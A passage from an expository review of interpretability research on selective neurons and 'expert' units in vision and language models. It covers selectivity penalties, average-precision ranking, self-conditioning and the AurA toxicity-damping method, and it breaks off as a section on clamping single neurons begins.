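A network could satisfy the penalty without really becoming less selective, for example by adding a constant to every activation. Adding 10 to averages of 6 and 2 reduces the index from 0.5 to 0.14 (4/28) without removing any information. Leavitt and Morcos therefore checked precision too, and it also fell. Adding a constant would not have lowered precision, because it leaves the order of a unit's most activating images unchanged.

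The network could also move its selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, this maximum fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had not merely moved the selectivity into mixtures. In those two layers, the maximum was similar at every strength of penalty. When they penalised only the last three layers, ResNet18 gained less than half a point of accuracy and ResNet20 became less accurate. Selectivity therefore seems to be more useful near the output than in earlier layers.

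These results are compatible with the damage to recognition of bedrooms and ski resorts. A network that has learned a channel for detecting beds may depend on it, even though training could have produced an equally accurate network without one. The penalty targets selectivity for classes, so a channel that responds equally to wheels on cars, trucks and buses is penalised less than a channel that responds to one class. The experiment therefore does not establish that networks can do without detectors for features that several classes share.

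In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos examined how selectivity affects performance on altered images. According to a review, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), they found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images, while increasing it could make them more robust to small changes designed to cause errors.

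### Selectivity early in training

It is puzzling that networks learn class selectivity if they can do without most of it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs, it fell in the first three of the network's four blocks but stayed high in the last.

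They then applied the selectivity penalty to the first three blocks at different times, with α = −20. Penalising selectivity from the start made the network clearly less accurate. Starting the penalty after the first epoch, or at any point up to the fifth, had little effect.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that early selectivity is essential to successful training. Their apparent disagreement with Leavitt and Morcos comes mostly from the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos found the two-point gain in ResNet18 at α = −1, and at that strength Ranadive and colleagues found little difference between penalising selectivity from the start, penalising it later and not penalising it at all. Both studies found that much stronger penalties hurt performance when applied from the start.

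A network that had the strong penalty for only the first four epochs caught up by epoch 20, so "essential" is also too strong a word. Perhaps the network went through its selective phase later than usual, or perhaps a large penalty disrupts any network that has not yet learned anything. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that an untrained network behaves almost like a linear one, so all its layers can pick up the same crude cues to the class. They found that early and late layers had unusually similar activations at this stage, which fits the idea but does not test it.

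They also removed channels at different points in training. Removing the most selective channels did more damage in the first epochs than later. In the first three blocks, however, removing random channels did more damage than removing the most selective ones at every stage of training.

Ranadive and colleagues found that removing selective channels in the last block did more damage than removing random ones. This conflicts with Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers of the same type of network, trained on the same images. Redundancy probably explains the difference, since Morcos and colleagues removed one channel at a time, while Ranadive and colleagues removed more and more of them together. If five channels carry the same evidence for a class, removing one does little damage unless the others are removed too. Leavitt and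 Morcos cite an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues in which selectivity looked unimportant when units were removed one by one, but beneficial when they were removed in groups.

### Stating the claim so that it can fail

Much of this dispute arose because "selective units are important" can mean several things. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) restates the claim in four versions of increasing strength. The weakest is that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of what a network does, a claim no experiment could refute. The next predicts only that such neurons exist. The third predicts that removing them will lower accuracy.

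The strongest version of the claim that image networks need their selective units predicts which images they will classify less accurately without those units, and by how much. For example, removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. A rival hypothesis is that networks rely more on combinations of neurons than on single ones. If so, removing a curve-selective combination should lower accuracy more than removing any single neuron.

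The class-by-class ablations come close to testing the first half of this, but they do not test the rival explanation, because the random directions used for comparison were not selective for anything. Leavitt and Morcos praise the GAN experiments as a good example because they involve predicting which objects will change when particular units are changed.

They conclude that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding networks, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues call interpreting single units "necessary and meaningful". Both positions are compatible with the data because they answer different questions. A particular network's reliance on one bed channel can help explain why it fails on bedrooms, while the training experiments are better evidence of what any accurate network must contain.

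### Neurons that respond to speckle

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tested a related assumption, that the neurons which respond most to a problem are the ones to repair. The problem they studied was speckle, the grainy noise in radar images of the Earth. Their main model, SARMAE, is a vision transformer trained on radar images. It receives 49 of an image's 196 patches and reconstructs the rest. They generated simple scenes of edges, stripes and blocks so that they had a clean and a speckled version of each. They scored each reconstruction by its correlation with the clean scene in the hidden patches.

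The researchers surveyed the model's MLP neurons and found 38 that responded more to speckle than to similar patterns, and 36 of them still did so when most of the image was hidden. To repair a neuron, they ran the model on the speckled scene but gave that neuron the activation it had on the clean scene. Repairing all 36 made the reconstruction slightly worse, by 2.5% of the loss that speckle had caused.

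Singh and Krishna then ranked the neurons in the first MLP by attribution, defined here as the difference between a neuron's clean and noisy activations multiplied by the gradient of the reconstruction score. Repairing the top 64 recovered 44.1% of the loss on new scenes. In a separate set of scenes, repairing random groups of 64 neurons from the same layer recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. None of the top 64 was among the 36 speckle-selective neurons.

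The repair might have worked indirectly, by bringing the selective neurons in later layers back towards normal. The researchers tested this by repairing the 64 neurons while holding the 36 selective ones at their noisy values, and 96.5% of the improvement remained. Giving the 64 neurons clean activations from a different scene made the reconstruction worse, even when the change was equally large. The 64 neurons therefore carried information about the particular scene, while the speckle neurons mostly responded to the skewed distribution of brightness values that speckle produces.

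The two groups differ in size and location as well as in how they were chosen, since the 36 are spread over all 12 layers. A closer comparison used equal numbers of neurons outside the first MLP. Repairing those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8% of the loss, while repairing those chosen by selectivity made it 3.1% worse. Attribution's advantage is unsurprising, because it ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the score being measured. The selective neurons' failure to help is more informative.

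This does not count against the bed and snow channels, because they respond to what the network has to recognise, whereas speckle neurons respond to noise that obscures it. A neuron can signal that an image is noisy without holding any of the detail the noise hides. Singh and Krishna also tested the selective neurons in only one model.

The speckle neurons also affected a second task, in which a simple classifier used the model's activations to identify types of land cover in real radar images. Giving all 38 neurons the values they take on speckled images, while the rest of the input was free of added speckle, caused 31.7% of the accuracy loss that speckle causes. Doing the same to a random group of 64 neurons caused 0.8%. But setting the 38 to zero on the same images had no clear effect, and neither did repairing them on speckled images. The classifier could therefore work without these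 neurons, even though wrong values in them reduced its accuracy.

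## Finding expert units in transformers with average precision

Network Dissection relies on masks, which sentences don't have, and a sentence's meaning may depend on several words at once. *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) therefore defines each concept by two sets of sentences, one with the concept and one without it, and measures how well each unit's activation separates the two sets.

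### The method step by step

The sentences came from OneSec, a collection that gives the dictionary meaning of one keyword in each sentence. Suau and colleagues used it to build 1,641 concepts. In 1,344 of them, which they call "sense" concepts, the positive sentences use the keyword with one particular meaning, and the negative sentences do not contain the keyword at all. In the other 297, the "homograph" concepts, every sentence contains the keyword, but the negative sentences use it with a different meaning. Each concept has between 100 and 1,000 sentences on each side. The procedure for one concept is:

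1. Run the model on every sentence and record each unit's activation at each token.
2. Keep only the unit's highest activation in each sentence, so that a sentence of any length gives one number per unit.
3. For each unit, sort the sentences from the highest number to the lowest.
4. Compute the average precision (AP) of that order.
5. Rank all the units by their AP.

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is also the average of a simple fraction. Go down the sorted list and, at each positive sentence, note what share of the sentences so far are positive. If there are P positives and the kth of them is at rank rₖ, then

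AP = (1/P) Σₖ k/rₖ

Suppose three sentences mention birds (+), three do not (−), and ranking them by a unit's activation gives the order + + − + − −. The positives are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so the AP is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3, or 0.917. If all three positives came first, the AP would be 1.

A unit that responds at random has an average precision (AP) roughly equal to the share of positives in the list. This is 0.5 when there are as many positives as negatives, but only about 0.09 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives. An AP of 0.6 is therefore unimpressive for the balanced list but strong evidence of an expert unit for the unbalanced one.

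The method involves no training. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022) later estimated in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* that ranking every unit of GPT-2 for one concept takes about 37 seconds on a graphics processor. They also pointed out that the method treats units as independent, so it can miss a concept that two units identify only in combination. It also misses any unit whose activation is unusually low when the concept is present.

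AP is a reasonable choice of score, though not the best. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by corrupting the labels. If a unit matches a concept, its score should fall both when half of the positive labels are removed and when random inputs are falsely labelled positive. On real units, AP fell in 99% of cases with missing labels and in 96% with false ones. AUROC fell in only 53% of cases with missing labels, because when a concept is rare, the few positives that now count as negatives hardly affect AUROC.

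AP failed one idealised version of the test, in which exactly half of the inputs are positive, because doubling the number of positive labels then makes every input positive and any unit scores 1. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how well each measure identifies the right description for units whose function is known, such as the outputs of a classifier. AP scored 0.69 out of 1, and ordinary correlation scored 0.88.

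### How many experts could be luck

In a search of hundreds of thousands of units, some will separate a few sentences by chance. Three positives and three negatives can be ranked in 20 orders, only one of which puts all the positives first. A unit whose activations are unrelated to the concept therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of perfect average precision. Suau and colleagues examined 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large, so with only six sentences, about 20,700 would look like perfect experts by chance.

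With 100 sentences on each side, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ possible orders, so a perfect score by luck is practically impossible. If none of the 414,720 units carried information about the concept, the highest AUROC among them would be just under 0.7. Luck clearly doesn't explain the best units Suau and colleagues found, many of which have an AP above 0.99.

Small samples remain a problem in recent work. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) used AP to look for neurons in Llama 3 8B that are selective for personality traits. The data were the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each of five traits. With 12 positives and 48 negatives, the highest-scoring of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons would reach an AUROC of about 0.9 even if none carried information about the trait.

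Harada and Hamada also selected a fixed number or percentage of the highest-ranked neurons, which would produce a set of "selective" neurons even from noise. The model does represent the traits in some form, since probes trained on 59 of the statements could usually identify the trait of the remaining one. But the ranking of single neurons needs to be checked on new statements.

### Detecting a word or a meaning

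A large sample makes it less likely that a unit scores well by chance, but a unit can still score well by detecting a cue that always accompanies the concept. For the sense concepts, the keyword is such a cue. Every positive sentence for "bird" contains the word "bird", and no negative sentence does. A unit that responded only to that word would have an average precision of 1. It would need to respond at only one token, because the method keeps the highest activation in the sentence.

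The homograph concepts remove this cue, and the scores fall sharply. In GPT-2 Large, the best unit for "bird" scored 0.9995 against sentences without the word, but no unit scored above 0.67 at distinguishing birds as animals from birds as food. For "inspiration", the best score was 1.0000 against sentences without the word and 0.41 at distinguishing two of its meanings. For "thanks", the scores were 1.0000 and 0.37.

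The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the share of positives differs between concepts. "Thanks" must have had far more negatives than positives, or even random units would have scored about 0.5. But the overall pattern is clear. In RoBERTa-Large, a model of similar age that reads text in both directions, the best unit scored above 0.90 for almost every sense concept, while the best scores for homographs varied widely.

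Some units distinguish between meanings of the same word. The best GPT-2 Large unit for "lead" separated the metal from an advantage in a race with an AP of 0.99. Another unit separated two meanings of "suspension", a temporary halt and a mixture of particles in a fluid, equally well. These units cannot rely on the keyword alone, but they may respond to words that tend to appear with one meaning, such as "zinc" or "copper" near "lead".

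So for most sense concepts, the results support the claim that a unit detects a word, but more evidence is needed to claim that it detects the word's meaning. (Word identity also confounds some measures of superposition.) A stricter test for a bird unit would include positive sentences about sparrows and nests that never use the word "bird", and negative sentences that use "bird" in another sense.

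### Where the experts are

Suau and colleagues counted a layer as having acquired a concept if at least one of its units reached an AP of 0.95. In GPT-2 Large, early layers acquired more sense concepts than late ones. The decline with depth was smaller in RoBERTa-Large. Homograph concepts were spread across the layers, but few appeared in the first blocks.

This would be expected if many sense experts detect words. A word's identity is available at the start of the network, but working out which meaning it has requires information from the rest of the sentence, which the attention blocks have to bring in. Suau and colleagues instead suggest that models which generate text accumulate concepts early, and they compare this to a similar pattern other researchers had seen in image generators.

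Only 184,320 of the 414,720 units are MLP neurons. The rest are coordinates of attention's queries, keys and values, and of the outputs that the attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream. MLP neurons in GPT-2 Large acquired about 3.5 times as many concepts as the queries, keys and values, and more than ten times as many as either set of block outputs.

Differences in the number of units probably don't explain these gaps on their own, since there are only a third more neurons than query, key and value coordinates, and four times as many as outputs of either block. The gaps fit the argument about privileged bases, since only the neurons have one.

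In RoBERTa-Large, the median sense concept had 7 experts out of 221,184 units, counting only units with an AP of at least 0.95, and most concepts had fewer than 50. Suau and colleagues conclude that transformers dedicate very specific groups of units to different concepts. Near-perfect detectors are rare by this count, but they may not be dedicated to a single concept, because the same unit could be an expert for both chairs and tables.

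### Overlap between concepts

To see which concepts share units, Suau and colleagues took the 1% of units with the highest AP for each concept. They measured the overlap between two such sets, A and B, as the number of units in both divided by the number in either:

Ω = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In RoBERTa-Large, each set has about 2,200 units. Two random sets of that size would share about 22 units, an overlap of 0.005. "Chair" in the sense of a seat had an overlap of 0.458 with "table", or about 1,390 shared units. Its next-best matches among the sense concepts were "bed" and "cup". "Chair" in the sense of a professor's position overlapped most with "fellow" and "director".

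These overlaps can't come from units that respond only to the keyword, since "chair" and "table" are different words. They are better evidence than the sense scores for the view that units reflect meaning, or at least the topics and vocabulary that related words share. But most of the 2,200 units in each set are much weaker detectors than the handful with an AP above 0.95. The overlap mainly reflects these weaker units, so we can infer little from it about whether the few best experts are shared.

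The choice of negative sentences can also affect overlap. Harada and Hamada found that the top 10% of neurons for different personality traits overlapped far less than random sets would, which they interpret as a sign that the traits have largely separate neurons. However, their design uses positive statements for one trait as negative statements for the other four. A neuron that activates more on statements about extraversion than on the rest will score high for extraversion and tend to score lower for the other traits, so even random activations would produce less overlap than random sets of neurons. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method is not designed to find neurons that respond to two traits together.

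### Whether more experts mean a better model

Suau and colleagues also used AP to compare whole models. They defined a model's concept expertise as the share of concepts for which its best unit reaches a threshold γ:

X(γ) = (number of concepts whose best AP is at least γ) / (number of concepts)

Suau and colleagues then compared expertise with published results on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. Expertise predicted the scores with an average r² (the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship) of 0.833, compared with 0.408 for model size and 0.826 for scores on other tasks. They concluded that counting experts could replace the usual practice of training a model further on each task and testing it.

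The evidence for this relationship is weak. The researchers examined ten models, but only five had usable published results, and only four did for several tasks. They chose the thresholds, 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs, because those values gave the highest r². As a check, they chose thresholds using some of the tasks, and these nearly matched the best thresholds for the remaining tasks. But the same few models supplied the results for every task, so the check does not show that the relationship would hold for other models.

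The numbers behind the combined score reveal a further problem:

| Model | GLUE score | Sense concepts acquired (of 1,344) | Homograph concepts acquired (of 297) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 76.8 | 49 | 17 |
| BERT-base | 78.3 | 14 | 17 |
| BERT-large | 80.5 | 101 | 17 |
| XLM | 83.1 | 125 | 16 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 88.5 | 197 | 15 |

The better models acquired slightly fewer homograph concepts, with a correlation of −0.96. Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so choosing the threshold with the highest r² can mean choosing one at which better models have fewer experts. The combined score still increases with performance because there are over four times as many sense concepts as homographs. The data show that the better of these five models had more units that pick out particular keywords almost perfectly. To test whether expertise predicts performance in general, researchers would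 need to fix the thresholds in advance and apply them to new models.

### Comparison with human judgements

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used expert overlap to test whether models group words as people do. They tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text in the same order. They used a language model to generate positive sentences for each word, half of them facts and half very short stories. The negative sentences came from the sets for other words.

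They first tested on GPT-2 whether the method finds the same experts each time. For each word, they drew eight random samples from a pool of 7,000 sentences. The sets of experts had an overlap of about 0.8, and using more than 300 positive sentences made little difference. Experts found by chance in one sample would not reappear so often in the others. But every sample came from the same pool, and the prompts required the model that wrote the sentences to name the concept. A unit that detects the keyword would therefore be just as stable as one that detects the concept.

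The main test used 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences per word. For 1,000 pairs of words, it compared the overlap between the two words' experts with people's judgements of how similar the words were. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), 0.77 for the 1 billion parameter model and 0.79 for the 12 billion parameter model. Agreement between people, measured the same way, was 0.84.

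These correlations used every unit with an AP above 0.5, which Fedzechkina and colleagues treat as the line between a positive and a negative association with the concept. However, 400 of the 1,400 sentences were positives, so chance is about 0.29, and many units below 0.5 also respond more to the concept than to other things. Of the thresholds they tried, 0.5 was the lowest and gave the closest match to human judgements. At stricter thresholds, many pairs of words had no experts in common, especially in the smallest model. Comparing the AP values of all units, with no threshold, worked about as well as using the best threshold. The agreement with people therefore seems to depend more on weak evidence from many units than on a few excellent detectors.

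Fedzechkina and colleagues contrast their result with word embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for words. The similarity between embeddings had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the human judgements. This comparison favours the experts, because they came from 1,400 sentences, while the embedding for each word came from the model's final layer after it had read that word alone. A fairer test would also give the embeddings full sentences. Fedzechkina et al. (2026) report in *ExpertLens*, the journal version of the study, that the experts also outperform sentence embeddings and SAE features.

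### Categories and their members

The 2025 study also tested whether the models represent category membership, such as the fact that dogs are animals. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose ten categories with four members each, for example "animal" with "dog", "cat", "cheetah" and "horse". They found the units that were experts for all four members and calculated what percentage of these were also experts for the category word.

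In the largest model, 42% of the units that the four animals had in common were also experts for "animal". Across categories, the figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared these results with two baselines. Matching category words with random category members, such as "animal" with "jacket", "liver", "doctor" and "red", gave figures between 0.6% and 9.2%. Matching each category word with the members of a random category, such as "animal" with four items of clothing, gave figures between 2.7% and 14.6%.

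The baselines rule out that any group of words would share this many experts with any category word. They do not test whether "animal" has a special position above "dog" and "cat". Testing that would require replacing "animal" with a fifth animal, such as "sheep", and checking whether it shares fewer of the units. It might well share more, because Fedzechkina and colleagues found that category words overlapped less with their members than some of the members did with one another. For instance, "vehicle" shared fewer experts with "motorcycle" and "bicycle" than those two shared with each other. The result is good evidence that related words share units, but not that the units encode a hierarchy.

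The threshold also affects where experts appear. In the largest Pythia model, MLP units with an AP above 0.5 generally became more common with depth, but those above 0.9 were more common in the earlier layers, as in the 2020 study. One explanation is that the strictest threshold favours units that detect a single word, which a network can do early, while a lower one also includes later units that respond to a whole subject.

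## Switching expert units on and turning them down

A high average precision (AP) supports only the detection claim. Testing the causal claim requires changing the unit's activation while the model generates text. Researchers at Apple first raised the activations of expert units to make a concept appear, and later lowered them to suppress toxic language.

### Fixing experts at their usual value

In 2022, Suau and colleagues introduced a method called self-conditioning, which they motivate with Bayes' rule. Let p(x) be the probability that a model writes the text x, and p(c | x) the probability that x contains the concept c. The probability of x, given that the text must contain c, is then

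p(x | c) ∝ p(c | x) p(x)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", which holds here because the omitted factor 1/p(c) is the same for every text. The formula is a product of experts, where "expert" means one of the multiplied probabilities, not a unit. The factor p(x) favours fluent text, and p(c | x) favours text about the concept. Earlier methods took p(c | x) from outside the model. FUDGE, for example, trains a separate classifier to predict whether a topic will come up. Suau and colleagues hypothesise that the model already has p(c | x) in its expert units and uses it when generating text.

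The formula doesn't imply that raising a detector's activation makes a model write about the thing it detects. That has to be tested, and the test has three steps:

1. Rank all units by their AP for the concept and take the top k.
2. Average each unit's recorded activations over the positive sentences.
3. Hold each unit at its average while the model writes, whatever the text so far.

The recorded activation is the unit's highest in each sentence, so the average is a typical peak. A unit that would normally peak at one word in a sentence about birds now stays at that level for every word, which would rarely happen with ordinary text.

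With the opening "Once upon a time" and the experts for "bird", GPT-2 Large produced the following:

| Units fixed (k) | Continuation |
|---|---|
| 0 | A friend who used to teach high school English |
| 40 | Treasures worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a horse |
| 60 | An invasion of house sparrows |
| 80 | Ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings" |
| 200 | A few broken phrases, then "bird" over and over |

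The 200 units are 0.048% of those the researchers examined. They use the formula to explain the collapse, arguing that fixing more experts strengthens p(c | x) until p(x) no longer keeps the text fluent. *Steering into New Embedding Spaces* (2025) reports a similar drawback when the method is used to make multilingual models write in a chosen language.

The method can also induce one meaning of a word. Fixing 50 experts for the racing sense of "lead" produced a sentence about a podium, while fixing 100 experts for the metal produced one about nickel, zinc and copper. The method failed for "work", whose best unit had an AP of only 0.85. With 40 units the text was not clearly about work, and with 100 it mostly repeated the word. Suau and colleagues take this as evidence that the method needs good experts, but these are single examples, and the text for "bird" also collapsed despite near-perfect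 experts.

### Gender parity

In a larger experiment, Suau and colleagues measured how many units it takes to change a model's choice of pronoun. They gave GPT-2 Medium 1,037 openings such as "The nurse said that", fixed between 0 and 300 experts for "woman" or "man", and sampled 100 continuations at each setting. They then found the number of experts at which the model was as likely to write "she" or "her" as "he" or "his".

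The median number of units needed was about 15 for "woman" and 4 for "man", out of roughly 221,000. More biased openings needed more units. Openings about nurses often took more than 20 "man" experts, and some about warriors and priests took more than 20 "woman" experts. Across occupations, the correlation between the model's initial bias and the number of units needed was, in absolute value, 0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man".

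The researchers compared fluency using perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 70 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 70 equally likely tokens. At parity, the median perplexity for "woman" was 69.5 with self-conditioning and 85.4 with FUDGE. For "man", the medians were 64.6 and 83.3.

This comparison favours self-conditioning because the researchers set FUDGE's target to the single word "woman" or "man" but scored it on pronouns. At strong settings, FUDGE generated the target word itself with a probability above 0.9. The test would have been fairer with "she" and "her" as targets.

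Suau and colleagues also fixed other groups of 30 units to check that the choice of units matters. They used two openings, raising "man" experts after "The nurse said that" and "woman" experts after "The doctor said that". The top 30 units by AP made the target pronoun more likely than any lower-ranked group, and more likely than ten random groups on average. This supports the causal claim, although two openings is a small sample. The effect generally weakened further down the ranking, but it rose again for units 121 to 150 in the nurse example and 91 to 120 in the doctor example, so AP is only a rough guide to how much a unit affects the output.

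### Why zeroing experts did not remove a concept

Suau and colleagues remark in their 2022 paper that setting expert units to zero was not an effective way to remove a concept. They give no numbers, but the remark bears on whether the units are necessary, which raising their activations doesn't test.

Raising the experts' activations is enough to make the model write about a concept, but only if the rest of the network is intact to turn the signal into sentences. Setting those activations to zero does not stop the model from writing about birds, which suggests that the experts are not necessary and counts against the claim that the ability is located in them.

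Redundancy is one possible reason for the failure, and timing is another. A bird detector responds to text the model has already processed, so it may be nearly inactive just before the model generates its first mention of a bird. Zeroing it then would change little, while raising it to its peak would change a lot.

Zeroing selective neurons can do specific damage in other tasks. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about recordings, such as whether a speaker sounds angry. They looked for neurons whose average activation was higher for one label than for the others, both in recordings and in written descriptions. For 42 of 72 combinations of model and label, shifting these neurons towards the label made the model give that answer significantly more often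 than shifting random neurons did.

They then zeroed growing numbers of these neurons in three models, on four tasks each. In 10 of the 12 cases, accuracy fell first on the task the neurons were selected for. In Qwen2.5-Omni, zeroing about 1,600 neurons was enough to reduce accuracy on emotions by more than a tenth, while accuracy on the other tasks held up until about 72,000 were zeroed. One likely reason for the contrast with GPT-2 is that these models had to detect something in the input, whereas a model writing freely can end up writing about birds in many ways.

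Even here, the evidence for localisation is weak. Zeroing an equal number of neurons chosen only for their response to recordings did about as much damage, although many of the neurons in the two sets were different.

### Damping in proportion to expertise

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, returned to the problem of removing a concept, this time with toxic language. Their method, AurA, turns units down instead of off, and turns down the best detectors most. They defined the concept with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia and scored each unit by AUROC, because its chance level is 0.5 whatever the share of positives. AurA multiplies the activation of every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 by

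α = 1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

The factor that multiplies a unit's activation falls from 1 for a unit at chance to 0 for a perfect detector. For example, the ranking + + − + − −, which has an AP of 0.917, contains nine pairs of one positive and one negative sentence. The first two positives rank above all three negatives, and the last positive ranks above two, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.889, and the factor is 1 − 2 × (0.889 − 0.5) = 0.22, which would reduce an activation of 5 to 1.1.

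In the models tested, the strongest damping factors were roughly 0.2 to 0.3, corresponding to an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90. No unit detected toxicity as reliably as the best GPT-2 unit detected the word "bird". Multiplying a unit's weights and bias by the damping factor α has the same effect as multiplying its activation, so the change can be made permanent without slowing the model.

To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model 5,000 openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. The score is the probability that a classifier labels at least one of the 25 as toxic. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text to check for damage to ordinary language. For comparison, they zeroed the top k experts, choosing the k that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by less than 2.

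| Model | Tuned zeroing: toxicity | Perplexity | AurA: toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.1-fold lower | −0.17 | 1.3-fold lower | −0.96 |
| Falcon-7B | 1.1-fold lower | −0.01 | 2.1-fold lower | +0.52 |
| Falcon-40B | almost unchanged | −0.01 | 1.6-fold lower | +0.24 |
| MPT-7B | 1.1-fold lower | +0.06 | 1.8-fold lower | +0.34 |
| MPT-30B | 1.1-fold lower | +0.06 | 1.6-fold lower | +0.26 |
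| Llama 2 7B | 2.9-fold lower | +1.94 | 1.7-fold lower | +1.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7-fold lower | +0.54 | 2.2-fold lower | +0.72 |

AurA's largest reduction in toxicity was 2.2-fold, in Mistral-7B, where perplexity rose by 0.72. Tuned zeroing reduced toxicity 3.7-fold in the same model, with a smaller rise in perplexity. Zeroing also did better than AurA in Llama 2, but it barely worked in the other five models. Of the seven models, only Mistral and Llama 2 have gated MLPs. Suau and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference but did not test it.

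AurA's main advantage is that it needs no tuning. In MPT-7B, multiplying the outputs of a tuned number of experts by a single tuned factor cut toxicity 2.3-fold, more than AurA did, but raised perplexity by 0.92. Poor settings can ruin a model. Zeroing every unit in MPT-7B with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity by more than 1,000.

Damping random units in MPT-7B raised perplexity but left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the toxicity experts have a specific causal effect. It doesn't show that toxicity is located in a small group of units, because AurA changes every unit that scores even slightly above chance.

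### What damping costs and where it fails

Perplexity on Wikipedia does not reflect all of the damage. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, AurA reduced Falcon-7B's score from 38.2% to 22.7%. Suau and colleagues found that some of the lost answers were correct but longer than the scoring allowed, and counting these would reduce the drop from 15.5 points to about 9. In Mistral-7B, tuned zeroing had better results on toxicity than AurA but lowered the TriviaQA score by 6.5 points, compared with 2.6 for AurA, and perplexity did not reflect this larger drop.

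Human raters also compared continuations from each model with and without AurA. On average, they judged AurA's version less toxic in 35% of pairs and the original less toxic in 14%. They found AurA's version less coherent in 32% of pairs and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, it was less coherent in half of the pairs.

The example sentences limit what the method can suppress. When the researchers told Falcon-7B-instruct to complete a text without saying anything nice, AurA lowered the toxicity score from 0.68 to 0.27. When they asked for the words of a combative, unethical and foolish person, the score fell only from 0.77 to 0.70. The researchers suggest that the Wikipedia comments used as examples did not capture ideas such as "unethical" and "foolish".

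Some later methods change fewer activations to try to limit side effects. *SGM* (2025) applies AurA's factor in models that also process images, but only to neurons above a chosen AUROC. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) changes a neuron only when its activation is in the range typical of the concept.

Another approach does not use expert units. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* that many interventions replace an activation a with ωa + β. Self-conditioning sets ω to 0 and β to the concept's average, while AurA sets ω to α and β to 0. Their own method, Linear-AcT, fits both numbers for each activation so that its values on toxic text are distributed much like those on non-toxic text. It reduced toxicity 7.5-fold in Gemma 2 2B and 4.3-fold in Llama 3 8B, compared with 2.0-fold and 3.1-fold for AurA.

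In Gemma, Linear-AcT worked best on the outputs of normalisation layers, which rescale activations, rather than on MLP units. It raised the model's perplexity by 0.81, compared with 0.21 for AurA. Even so, the result shows that suppressing toxicity doesn't require singling out the units that detect it.

The 2024 AurA study tested the method only on toxicity but predicted that it would work for other concepts. Rodríguez and colleagues tried AurA on truthfulness, using multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. AurA changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in both models, while Linear-AcT raised it by 5 to 8 points.

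### Changing a probe but not the answer

Harada and Hamada tested whether AP-selected neurons for personality traits affect what Llama 3 8B does. They gave the model a questionnaire statement and asked it to name the trait described. To push the model from the correct trait to a target trait, they fixed the target's neurons near the top of their usual range and the correct trait's neurons near the bottom. They recorded both the model's answer and the prediction of a probe, a simple classifier trained on the residual stream.

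The probe experiment changed the top 30% of neurons in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. For some traits, the probe's prediction switched to the target trait in more than 80% of cases. Most of this effect came from raising the activations of the target trait's neurons. Lowering those of the correct trait's neurons without raising the target's mostly scattered the predictions among the other traits.

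The model's own answers were much harder to change. Intervening only in layer 16 almost never produced the target answer. Changing the top 30% of neurons in the whole model (roughly 138,000) produced it about half the time at best. When the target was agreeableness or negative emotionality, the model often answered "extraversion" instead.

The probe result is less impressive than it looks. The neurons in layer 16 add their output directly to the vector that the probe reads, so holding thousands of them at extreme values will almost inevitably move it. Harada and Hamada also chose and tested the neurons on the same 60 statements and report no comparison with random neurons. The weak effect on answers is more informative, because it shows that a large change in what a probe detects can leave the model's answers mostly unchanged. Harada and Hamada suggest that other parts of the network compensate.

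### Clamping a single neuron

Steering text toward a concept may also take more than one neuron. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares two interventions as part of an audit of 17 models that also covers numbers, geography and languages. The first clamps the MLP neuron most selective for a concept, holding it at a fixed value. The second adds a direction to the residual stream, calculated as the average vector for sentences about the concept minus the average for neutral sentences.

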